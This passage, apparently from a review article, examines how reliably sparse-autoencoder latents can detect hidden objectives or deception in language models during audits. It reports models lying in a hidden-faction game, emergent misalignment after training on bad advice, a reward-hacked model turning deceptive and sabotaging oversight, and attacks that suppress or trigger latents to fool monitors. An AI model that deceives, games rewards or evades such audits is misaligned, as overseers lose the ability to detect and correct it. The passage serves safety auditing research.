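where each probability assumes that the model has the property. With values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, chosen only for illustration, the result is about 0.34, so the auditor would miss the property two times out of three. Watching several related latents raises the figure, but only if they miss different cases.

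### Another training run, another dictionary

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an old and small language model. Every SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose decoder column pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

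On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 9.8% were unstable (at most 5%). More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

How much this matters to an auditor depends on which latents are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most unstable latents respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This is reassuring if the concept of interest is broad and common. But unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a hidden objective would probably come up rarely too. The study did not test latents for safety-relevant concepts.

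Unstable latents from different runs aren't necessarily random noise. They lie in much the same region of activation space, but each run divides that region differently. To show how this can happen, the researchers built an artificial set of 100 features and squeezed 20 of them into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well. If a concept lies in such a region, the lack of a latent for it partly reflects how one training run happened to divide the space.

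The design of the SAE affects stability as well. At similar sparsity, 3.4% of latents were unstable in a JumpReLU SAE, compared with 0.3% in a plain ReLU SAE, which reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents were stable, yet many got labels that scored well in automatic tests. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would appear again in another run.

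A mismatch can also arise when the model changes but the dictionary stays the same. Developers often prune a finished model, deleting some of its weights so that it takes less compute to run. Gupte and colleagues applied existing SAEs to pruned models and found that the damage depended on the pruning method. Deleting the smallest weights regardless of how the model uses them did the most harm. Under every method, the middle layers were the most sensitive, and auditors often read those layers because they expect to find abstract concepts there.

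### One added adjective

Even when the dictionary and model are fixed, the set of active latents changes considerably with context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) starts from the idea that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents tracked concepts independently, adding the word "yellow" should activate some additional latents and leave those for the shovel active.

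They built 200 series of phrases by putting up to five compatible adjectives before a noun, inside the sentence "This is a …". For each phrase they recorded which latents fired on the noun itself. If S₀ is the set that fires on the noun alone and S_k the set that fires on it after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

R = |S₀ \ S_k| / |S₀|

where S₀ \ S_k contains the latents in the first set but not the second. R was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew as the researchers added adjectives. They found broadly the same pattern in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

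Some of this turnover may be harmless. A latent that tracks "the word right after *a*" should switch off when an adjective separates that word from *a*. Automatic labels also fit the lost latents slightly less well than those that stayed on, so an auditor may be less likely to have them on a list. Even so, the result is consistent with the turnover Li and colleagues saw when they replaced single words with synonyms.

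Bolik and colleagues then found that, in the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model had apparently represented the concept earlier and no longer did so at the layer that the SAE reads. About 80% of these latents had scores near zero on the noun, which suggests that their signal had faded rather than been suppressed by the adjective. An auditor who reads only the later layer would record a zero in all these cases.

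Absorption could explain part of the loss, if a latent for the more specific phrase fires in place of the general one. To test this, the researchers used Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption by training each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. The losses followed much the same pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

### Recall when the true features are known

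Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so it is hard to say how often latents miss them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. To make the data more realistic, some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others, as a golden retriever is a special case of a dog. The features share a 768-dimensional space, and each is a direction in that space, as SAEs assume.

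They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent with the feature closest to its direction. They then measured precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fired. Recall is another name for sensitivity. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

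The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. An F1 of 0.88 implies a recall of at least about 0.79, because recall would be 0.79 with perfect precision and higher with lower precision. So even under ideal conditions, the best SAE may have missed up to about a fifth of the occurrences of features for which it had a latent.

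With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features are not the closest match for any latent, and the F1 score leaves them out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary too small on purpose because they think SAEs for language models are also too small. The comparison with probes is somewhat uneven, since the probes were trained on the correct answers and tested on the 4,096 most common features. But the probes' success shows that the information was in the activations and that the SAEs failed to separate it out.

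Recall rose when the researchers let more latents fire at once, but precision fell. An auditor making an absence claim should therefore prefer a less sparse dictionary and accept more false alarms. But such a dictionary may be less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% to 11.8% as the number of active latents per token increased from 32 to 80.

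### Lies without a deception latent

The most direct test of a silent latent is to watch it while a model is known to be lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a text version of a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model is given an invented transcript of five rounds and told that it is the hidden leader of the minority faction. In round six, the other players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. The outcome is easy to score because the model either admits its faction or lies about it.

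All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once. Most of the leading models lied every time, while Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials. A version about snails and slugs, without the political terms, gave the same result in all six models they tried.

The researchers then examined Google's Gemma 2 model with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with automatic labels. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty" and monitored the matching latents while the model lied. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most examples. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. An auditor who checked only the four deception and falsehood latents would have seen little sign that the model was lying.

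The secrecy latent may not have detected the lies. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the latent might have fired just as strongly if the model had told the truth. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare lies with honest answers in the same game. They list additional control conditions as future work.

They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B by setting more than 100 hand-picked latents, including many with labels related to deception, to their minimum or maximum. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down latents for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering method itself worked.

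They report three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the model's text badly incoherent. Turning up a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read more like public apologies than moves in a game. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly. Apart from these exceptions, the failure of steering suggests that the labelled latents had little to do with how the model produced its lies, which points to wrong or misleading labels more than to latents that narrowly missed their thresholds. The researchers also mention the possibility that the latents involved in lying are so entangled with playing the game that suppressing them breaks both.

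A second experiment did not use the labels. The researchers wrote 149 prompts in which the model could trade on inside information, and sorted its responses into trades, responses that found the trade but did not carry it out, and refusals. They then compared each latent's average activity in the trades with its average in the refusals. In plots of the latents' combined activity, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters.

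This shows that a whole dictionary can carry information that a search by label misses. It does not show that the dictionary detected deception, because making an illegal trade is misconduct rather than a lie. The researchers list latents for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades among those that differed most between the groups. These could reflect differences in the wording of the prompts. The evidence consists of averages and plots, and the researchers did not test whether the pattern would predict responses to new prompts.

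DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. Their prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were part of a role. A model may represent bluffing in a game differently from deceiving a real user. The dormant latents are a clear example of what an absence claim can miss, but we can't estimate from this study how often this happens.

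### Lie detection from the whole dictionary

Even if the labelled latents are silent, information about the lie may be spread over other latents. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared lie detectors that read a model's raw activations with ones that read its SAE latents. They used a dictionary of 131,072 latents at a layer about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B. They trained seven types of probe, most of them on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie.

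They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random lie a higher deception score than a random honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The table shows results for a standard linear probe (logistic regression) and a "ceiling" probe, which the researchers trained on one half of each test set and tested on the other. The ceiling probe uses the model's state just after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.

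| Kind of lie | Linear probe, activations | Linear probe, latents | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

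Averaged over all seven types of probe, the latents scored within 0.04 of the raw activations on every test. The ceiling scores are the best evidence that the SAE had kept the signal, because there the probes had suitable examples to learn from and the latents lost almost nothing. A probe of this kind can add up weak evidence from thousands of latents, whereas an auditor who reads labels looks at a few latents one at a time. The "deception" latent could therefore stay at zero while the dictionary as a whole still distinguishes lies from honest answers in the same model. Moustafa and colleagues did not check this directly, since they did not look at labelled deception latents.

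Equal performance also means less when both methods do badly, and outside the first test the linear probes were at or below chance. The denial of a user's gender is the closest of the four tests to a hidden objective, because it uses models trained to know something and keep it secret. On that test, a linear probe on the latents scored 0.46. At its default cutoff it caught 11% of the lies, while the same probe on raw activations caught 22%. The latent probe also had lower recall on the other three tests. Moustafa and colleagues examined the latents at only one layer and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

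The linear probes fell short of the ceiling largely because of their training examples. Probes trained on other kinds of lie mostly failed, while probes trained on the kind being tested did much better. An auditor searching for an unknown hidden objective has no examples of the model concealing it, and so can only train probes on other kinds of lie.

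## How a found feature is confirmed, and when the find is false

When a latent fires, an auditor can test the specific hypothesis that the model represents a certain concept in a certain kind of text, and perhaps acts on it. The auditor can start by reading the latent again on new text, then run tests that don't depend on whether it fires. Steering uses the latent's decoder direction but not its encoder, so a token that pushes the latent over its threshold doesn't affect the result. Tests of behaviour and of training data don't require an SAE at all. A presence claim can therefore hold up even if the latent that prompted it is easy to silence or trigger.

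### What each check rules out

The auditor first runs the model on fresh inputs, because a search through a large dictionary turns up coincidences. Suppose 32,000 latents have nothing to do with deception, and each has a 1% chance of seeming to track it on the first set of texts. About 320 will pass, and about 3 of those will pass again on new texts. Fresh inputs also expose a latent that fired because of one odd token, even if an attacker put that token there. But a latent that responds to a word common in stories about deception will still pass.

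The auditor can catch that kind of latent with a selectivity test, which uses text that shares the vocabulary, topic and tone of the original but lacks the property. A latent that fires on both kinds of text does not track the property. DeLeeuw and colleagues' secrecy latent fired during lies but still needed this test. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) warns that the usual ways of selecting and validating latents do not generally separate abstract ones from ones tied to particular tokens.

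Even a selective latent may be a signal that the model computes but does not use. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how a latent varies with a behaviour does not, in general, determine the effect of changing the latent. Ordinary text moves a model's activations in only some directions, and an intervention can move them in others. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

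Guo and colleagues also tried to predict whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17–35% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are below chance, partly because they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases.

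The auditor therefore has to steer or ablate the latent and compare the result with matched controls, because any large enough push disturbs a model. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses latents with similar firing rates as controls in a physics model. Random directions of the same length are another option. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why controls matter. SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions still scored 0.57–0.62 on a test of editing a model's answers. Steering can also reveal a misleading label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering latents labelled as AI self-disclaimers gave one model a contemplative voice and made another speak as "we".

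A successful steering test shows what a model does when someone interferes with it. To show that the model has the property, the auditor needs to see the behaviour without steering, which rules out the possibility that the model merely represents the concept.

Finally, the auditor can look for a cause in the training data, ideally by training one copy of the model on the suspect data and another on harmless data from the same field. If the latent and the behaviour appear only in the first copy, they are not side effects of fine-tuning in general.

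### The persona latents behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied most of these checks to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The OpenAI study reproduced it with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples per subject. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

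The researchers measured misalignment as the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 prompts, with another model as the grader, and read samples of the flagged answers themselves. They then looked for latents that might explain it, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They computed each latent's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
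2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The cap on incoherence matters because strong steering garbles a model's text, and a grader could mistake some of the garbled answers for malice.

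The most powerful of the ten latents was one the researchers named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In conversations, it fires on jailbreaks, especially ones that tell the model to play a character without rules. To test its selectivity, they measured how well its peak activity distinguished these persona jailbreaks from other prompts. The AUROC was 0.96 against harmless requests and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. The second figure is more informative because other jailbreaks are much more similar to persona jailbreaks than harmless requests are.

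In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), adding the latent's direction steered the original GPT-4o into misalignment, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the badly trained models. The reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code but not for the one trained on bad legal advice, so the latent is probably only part of the mechanism.

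Some of the evidence did not involve the SAE. The graded answers show that the models were misaligned. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for writing insecure code, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". This result supports the same explanation, although it comes from a different model.

The training data also fit the explanation. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen the latent. When the researchers retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, about 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment, and the latent's activity also fell.

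Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad, but the latent's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The researchers see this as a possible early warning, although a claim that the model was misaligned at that point would have failed the behavioural check. The latent was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the 44 prompts. Other tests found that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the increase accompanied bad behaviour that the standard test did not detect.

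The researchers describe their study as a relatively easy audit because they already knew about the behaviour, could produce it at will, and had a copy of the model from before the bad training. To see how much they depended on this knowledge, they ranked the latents again using the training examples instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, so an auditor who read the top hundred labels might have found it without knowing what to look for. But to test it by steering, the auditor would still have needed a behaviour to measure.

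### Repeating the test with random latents

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, carried out a similar study on four open models. They took the 200 latents that had increased most after harmful training and picked out those with labels such as sarcasm, manipulation or jailbreaking. As controls, they drew 50 latents at random from the same 200. In the three models for which they report figures, steering with a random latent produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.22–4.63% for the chosen latents. Steering with just any latent that had changed would therefore not have the same effect.

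The averages are low because only 25 of the 126 chosen latents caused misalignment. A latent's rank by increase in activity did not predict its effect. An auditor who reported all 126 as causes based on their labels and activity would have been wrong about most of them. However, the few that worked could have very strong effects. A jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3 27B caused misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for harmful training itself.

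Reversing a behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent that can suppress a behaviour is not necessarily involved in producing it. Subtracting a misalignment latent often made a model behave well again, but so did strengthening an unrelated good one. In Llama, strengthening a latent for the model's description of itself as an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar latent that brought misalignment below 1%.

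A latent can also have a real effect that is much broader than the auditor thinks. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to find latents that contributed to bad answers, then steered with them. They studied broad misalignment and, separately, a model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The same latent ranked first in both cases, with effects far outside the typical range for random latents. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model inflammatory. An auditor who had studied only the first case might have called it a misalignment latent.

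Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each one activated the harmful latents, and the top pages were full of villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned without also making them incoherent, but training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the pages did. The rate of misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random pages. The content evidently matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text. The models' original training data is secret, so the researchers could not check whether the models had learned the features from these pages.

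### "Reasoning" latents that respond to phrases

Several research groups have reported finding latents for reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to falsify such claims in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026, published at ICML). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from web text.

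Researchers found the words and short phrases on which each latent fired most strongly. They inserted a few of these into web text that contained no reasoning, at the start, at scattered positions or in place of other words. Between 45% and 90% of the latents in each combination became significantly more active, although the insertions should have had little effect on a latent that tracked reasoning.

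That range includes small effects. Across the 14 combinations in the paper's main breakdown, 23–66% of latents showed a large effect, meaning that average activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also classified each latent by its strongest result from any insertion method, which raises the numbers somewhat. Even so, many latents that looked like reasoning detectors responded to a few words.

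The researchers examined 248 of the latents that had passed this test. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that made the latent fire at more than half its usual maximum, and paraphrased reasoning that kept it below 5% of that maximum. They concluded that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

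False firings count more against a presence claim than missed paraphrases do. Rewording stops many latents from firing, so a latent that misses some paraphrased reasoning may still be right when it fires. All 248 latents had false firings. However, the count of zero depends on a strict definition and on one model's judgement of which texts contain reasoning. It also covers only single latents, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread across many.

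The steering experiment adds little. It steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the latents, each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. None of the latents improved the model's reasoning. But the comparison is with an unsteered model, so the drops could reflect damage that any steering of that strength would cause.

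Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such latents. Suppose an activation vector for reasoning text consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength a, plus a part of strength b that varies with the content and is spread over m directions. A sparsity penalty λ takes a fixed amount, λ/2, off the value in each direction and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The varying part is thin in every direction, and the expected share of its energy that survives is at most

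√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If λ equals b, this is about 5% for 16 directions and less than 0.01% for 64. Even with a perfect set of directions, the SAE keeps the cue and loses the reasoning. The model is simplified, but the same could easily happen with deception, which takes many forms and often comes with stock words.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Retesting latents one at a time is slow, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* borrows a statistical method, called model-X knockoffs, for screening many together. For each latent, a researcher generates an artificial copy, or knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the procedure creates them without looking at the property of interest. The researcher then trains one classifier on the latents and knockoffs together and computes, for each latent j,

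W_j = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones win by at least t. The method keeps every latent with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average.

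The paper tests this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With q set at 10%, the method kept 129 of 512 latents, of which about 13 could be false on average. This guarantee requires the knockoffs to match the statistical behaviour of the latents, but the paper generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for values that are often exactly zero.

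The paper concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no information about sentiment, but the method can't show this. It limits false discoveries but not misses, so an informative latent may still fail the test because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The conclusion is an absence claim made without knowing the test's sensitivity.

Knockoffs would be less useful to an auditor than to a researcher studying sentiment. Like linear probes, they need labelled examples, which an auditor doesn't have when the objective is unknown. The paper also tested only the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, which is unlikely to include a latent for a rare objective. And a latent that passes the knockoff test is associated with the property but may not influence what the model does.

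### When confirmation fails or cannot be attempted

A latent firing is weak evidence on its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that in one realistic set-up, 77% of the latents that correlated with a concept were candidates for what it calls acting on noise. It advises against basing an automated action on a latent's raw activity or on its absence. A presence claim has a clear advantage over an absence claim only after the find has passed checks that don't share the latent's weaknesses.

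If a latent does not activate on new examples of the concept, or activates just as often on text that only resembles it, the auditor should withdraw or narrow the claim. For example, the auditor might narrow "a latent for deception" to "a latent for stories about secrets", which may be accurate but is not evidence about the model's honesty.

A failed steering test is harder to interpret. The latent may not cause the behaviour, or the model may have another way to produce it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also reports five cases in which a latent passed the test for either reading or steering but scored zero on the other, so a useful detector can have no effect when steered. A failed test doesn't show that the model lacks the behaviour. When DeLeeuw and colleagues steered latents labelled as deception-related, the result cast doubt on the labels, but the model was still lying.

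Steering sometimes produces a behaviour that the unsteered model never shows. For example, the original GPT-4o contained the toxic persona latent and became malicious under steering, but it was not misaligned on the same prompts without steering. In such a case, the auditor can report only that the model is capable of the behaviour.

Some checks may be impossible because an outside auditor may lack access to the model's weights, an earlier version of the model or its training data. The most difficult case is a hidden objective that the model acts on only when it detects no monitoring. A latent might correctly indicate this objective, yet every attempt to produce the behaviour could fail, just as it would if the latent had misfired. The auditor should then report the lead as neither confirmed nor ruled out.

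## How much each report should change belief

The detector's sensitivity, s, and its false-alarm rate, f, determine how much an audit result should change an auditor's opinion of a model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the detector fires when the model lacks the property. The detector here is the auditor's whole procedure, including the choice of which prompts to use and which latents to watch.

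### Likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then becomes

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the property is present divided by its probability if the property is absent. If a feature fires with probability s when the property is present and f when it is absent, the ratio is s / f for a firing and (1 − s) / (1 − f) for a silence. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the property is present, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

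If s is greater than f, the detector works better than chance, so a firing is evidence for the property and a silence is evidence against it, though possibly very weak evidence. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong for any such detector.

In an example from *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025), a blood test for prostate cancer has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, so a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 10.3 and a negative one multiplies them by 0.3. For an 80-year-old whose symptoms and age already suggest an 80% chance of cancer, a positive result raises the chance to about 97%. For a 25-year-old with a 0.5% chance, the same result leaves it below 5%. An auditor can likewise report how much a result multiplies the odds, called its likelihood ratio, even if readers disagree about how common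 hidden objectives are.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a detector with sensitivity s = 0.8 and false-positive rate f = 0.05. If the detector fires, the likelihood ratio is 16 and the probability rises from 10% to 64%. If it doesn't fire, the ratio is 0.21 and the probability falls from 10% to 2.3%.

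Suppose an adversary suppresses 90% of the true firings, which is about the rate at which Li and colleagues could switch off their selected latents. Sensitivity falls to 0.08. A firing then raises the probability only to 15%, and the absence of a firing lowers it only to 9.7%. Both reports are now much weaker evidence, so fragility alone does not favour presence claims over absence claims.

The difference comes from confirming the firings. Suppose the auditor checks every firing, and the checks reject 49 of every 50 false ones and keep all the true ones. This lowers f to 0.001. "Firing" now means a firing that passed the checks, and "silence" means that none passed.

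| Situation | s | f | Probability after a firing | Probability after a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, no suppression | 0.8 | 0.05 | 64% | 2.3% |
| No checks, suppression | 0.08 | 0.05 | 15% | 9.7% |
| Checks, no suppression | 0.8 | 0.001 | 98.9% | 2.2% |
| Checks, suppression | 0.08 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 9.3% |

With checks, a firing is still strong evidence of a hidden objective after suppression, but a silence is almost no evidence of absence. Suppression also makes presence claims much rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. The auditor would confirm a find in 8 of those 100 and in about 1 of the other 900. About nine in ten finds would be correct, but the auditor would miss 92 of the 100 models that have a hidden objective.

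Checks add little to the evidence from a detector's silence because, whatever the false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio for a silence can't be lower than 1 − s, where s is the detector's sensitivity. A confirmed firing without suppression multiplies the odds by 800. For a silence to divide them by 800, the detector would need a sensitivity of about 99.9%.

Under Bayes' rule, a silence is stronger evidence than a firing whenever the miss rate, 1 − s, is lower than the false-positive rate, f. With s = 0.99 and f = 0.05, a firing multiplies the odds by about 20, while a silence divides them by 95. Audits favour presence claims only because an auditor can check firings but not silences.

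If the checks shared the SAE's weaknesses and let through half of the false firings, f would be 0.025 instead of 0.001. A confirmed firing would then justify 78% confidence before suppression and 26% after it, only slightly better than with no checks.

Real checks would also reject some true firings. If they rejected half of them in the unsuppressed case, the probability of a hidden objective would still be 97.8% after a confirmed firing, but it would be 6.3% instead of 2.2% if no firing passed. The auditor can keep more information by recording a firing that failed its checks separately from silence. Here such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the model has a hidden objective and 0.049 if it doesn't, so the posterior probability of a hidden objective is 48%.

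### Adversaries who want false alarms

Some adversaries would gain from a false alarm. A competitor might want to delay a model's release, and a user might want to trigger a monitor so often that its operators start to ignore it. The attacks that Li and colleagues studied can switch latents on as well as off.

Suppose such an adversary raises f from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaves s at 0.8. Without checks, a firing now gives a probability of 15%, the same as when the adversary suppressed true firings. A silence still lowers the probability to 4.3%, so this attack weakens presence claims more than absence claims.

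The same checks as before would reduce f to 0.01, and a confirmed firing would again give a probability of 89.9%. But among the same 1,000 models, the auditor would have 530 firings to investigate instead of 125. If they had time to investigate only 125, chosen at random, they would confirm only about 19 of the 80 true ones. Finding nothing that passed the checks would then leave the probability at 8.3%. Many false alarms can therefore weaken absence claims too, because they use up the time the auditor needs to find the real cases.

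### Many quiet prompts with a shared cause

Auditors usually base an absence claim on many prompts. Suppose a deceptive model activates a certain latent on half of the prompts, independently each time. The probability that the latent stays inactive on ten prompts is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so observing this would be very strong evidence against deception.

Now add a 20% chance that the dictionary has no latent for the concept. In that case every prompt is silent, so the probability of ten silences from a deceptive model is

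0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.2008

This is about 200 times higher than the first estimate. The table shows what the auditor should believe after different numbers of silences, again starting from 10% and assuming no false alarms for simplicity.

| Silent prompts | If the latent certainly exists | If it is missing with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
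| 100 | practically zero | 2.2% |

After about five prompts have failed to activate the latent, further failures add almost no evidence, because they mainly rule out bad luck, which is no longer the most likely reason for a miss. Absorption, a misleading label, training that pushed the latent below its threshold, or a model that recognises tests could also cause one. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can provide no more information than that strategy reveals.

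Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Two backup pumps are of little use if both run on the same power supply. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In its model, adding more auditors of the same kind can't lower the miss rate below the rate of misses they all share, and a single auditor of a different kind can be better than any number of similar ones.

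In the example, suppose the auditor adds a second method that misses 40% of deceptive models, for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. If this method also finds nothing, the probability of deception falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. No number of extra prompts could lower it that far. *Who Audits Whom* warns, however, that methods with no shared parts may still miss the same difficult cases, in which case the second method would lower the probability by less.

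A missing latent is an extreme case, because it makes every prompt fail together. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) considers milder dependence, where every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ. The n observations are then worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 observations are worth about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 10. The paper is about impressive collections of positive results, so its warning applies to presence claims too. If a latent fires on 50 similar stories about betrayal, the auditor has much less than 50 times the evidence of one firing. A presence claim suffers less from this because the auditor can move on to a different kind of check instead of collecting more firings.

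If an audit requires that no prompt set off an alarm, adding prompts also makes an honest model more likely to fail. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies a rule that releases a model only if it passes every test. In its example, eight independent tests are enough to reach a chosen level of confidence in the released models. If the correlation between tests is 0.5, reaching the same level takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than one in ten good models pass them all. In an audit with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 on each prompt, an honest model has a 95% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 3,000 independent prompts.

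### What 3,000 silences can establish

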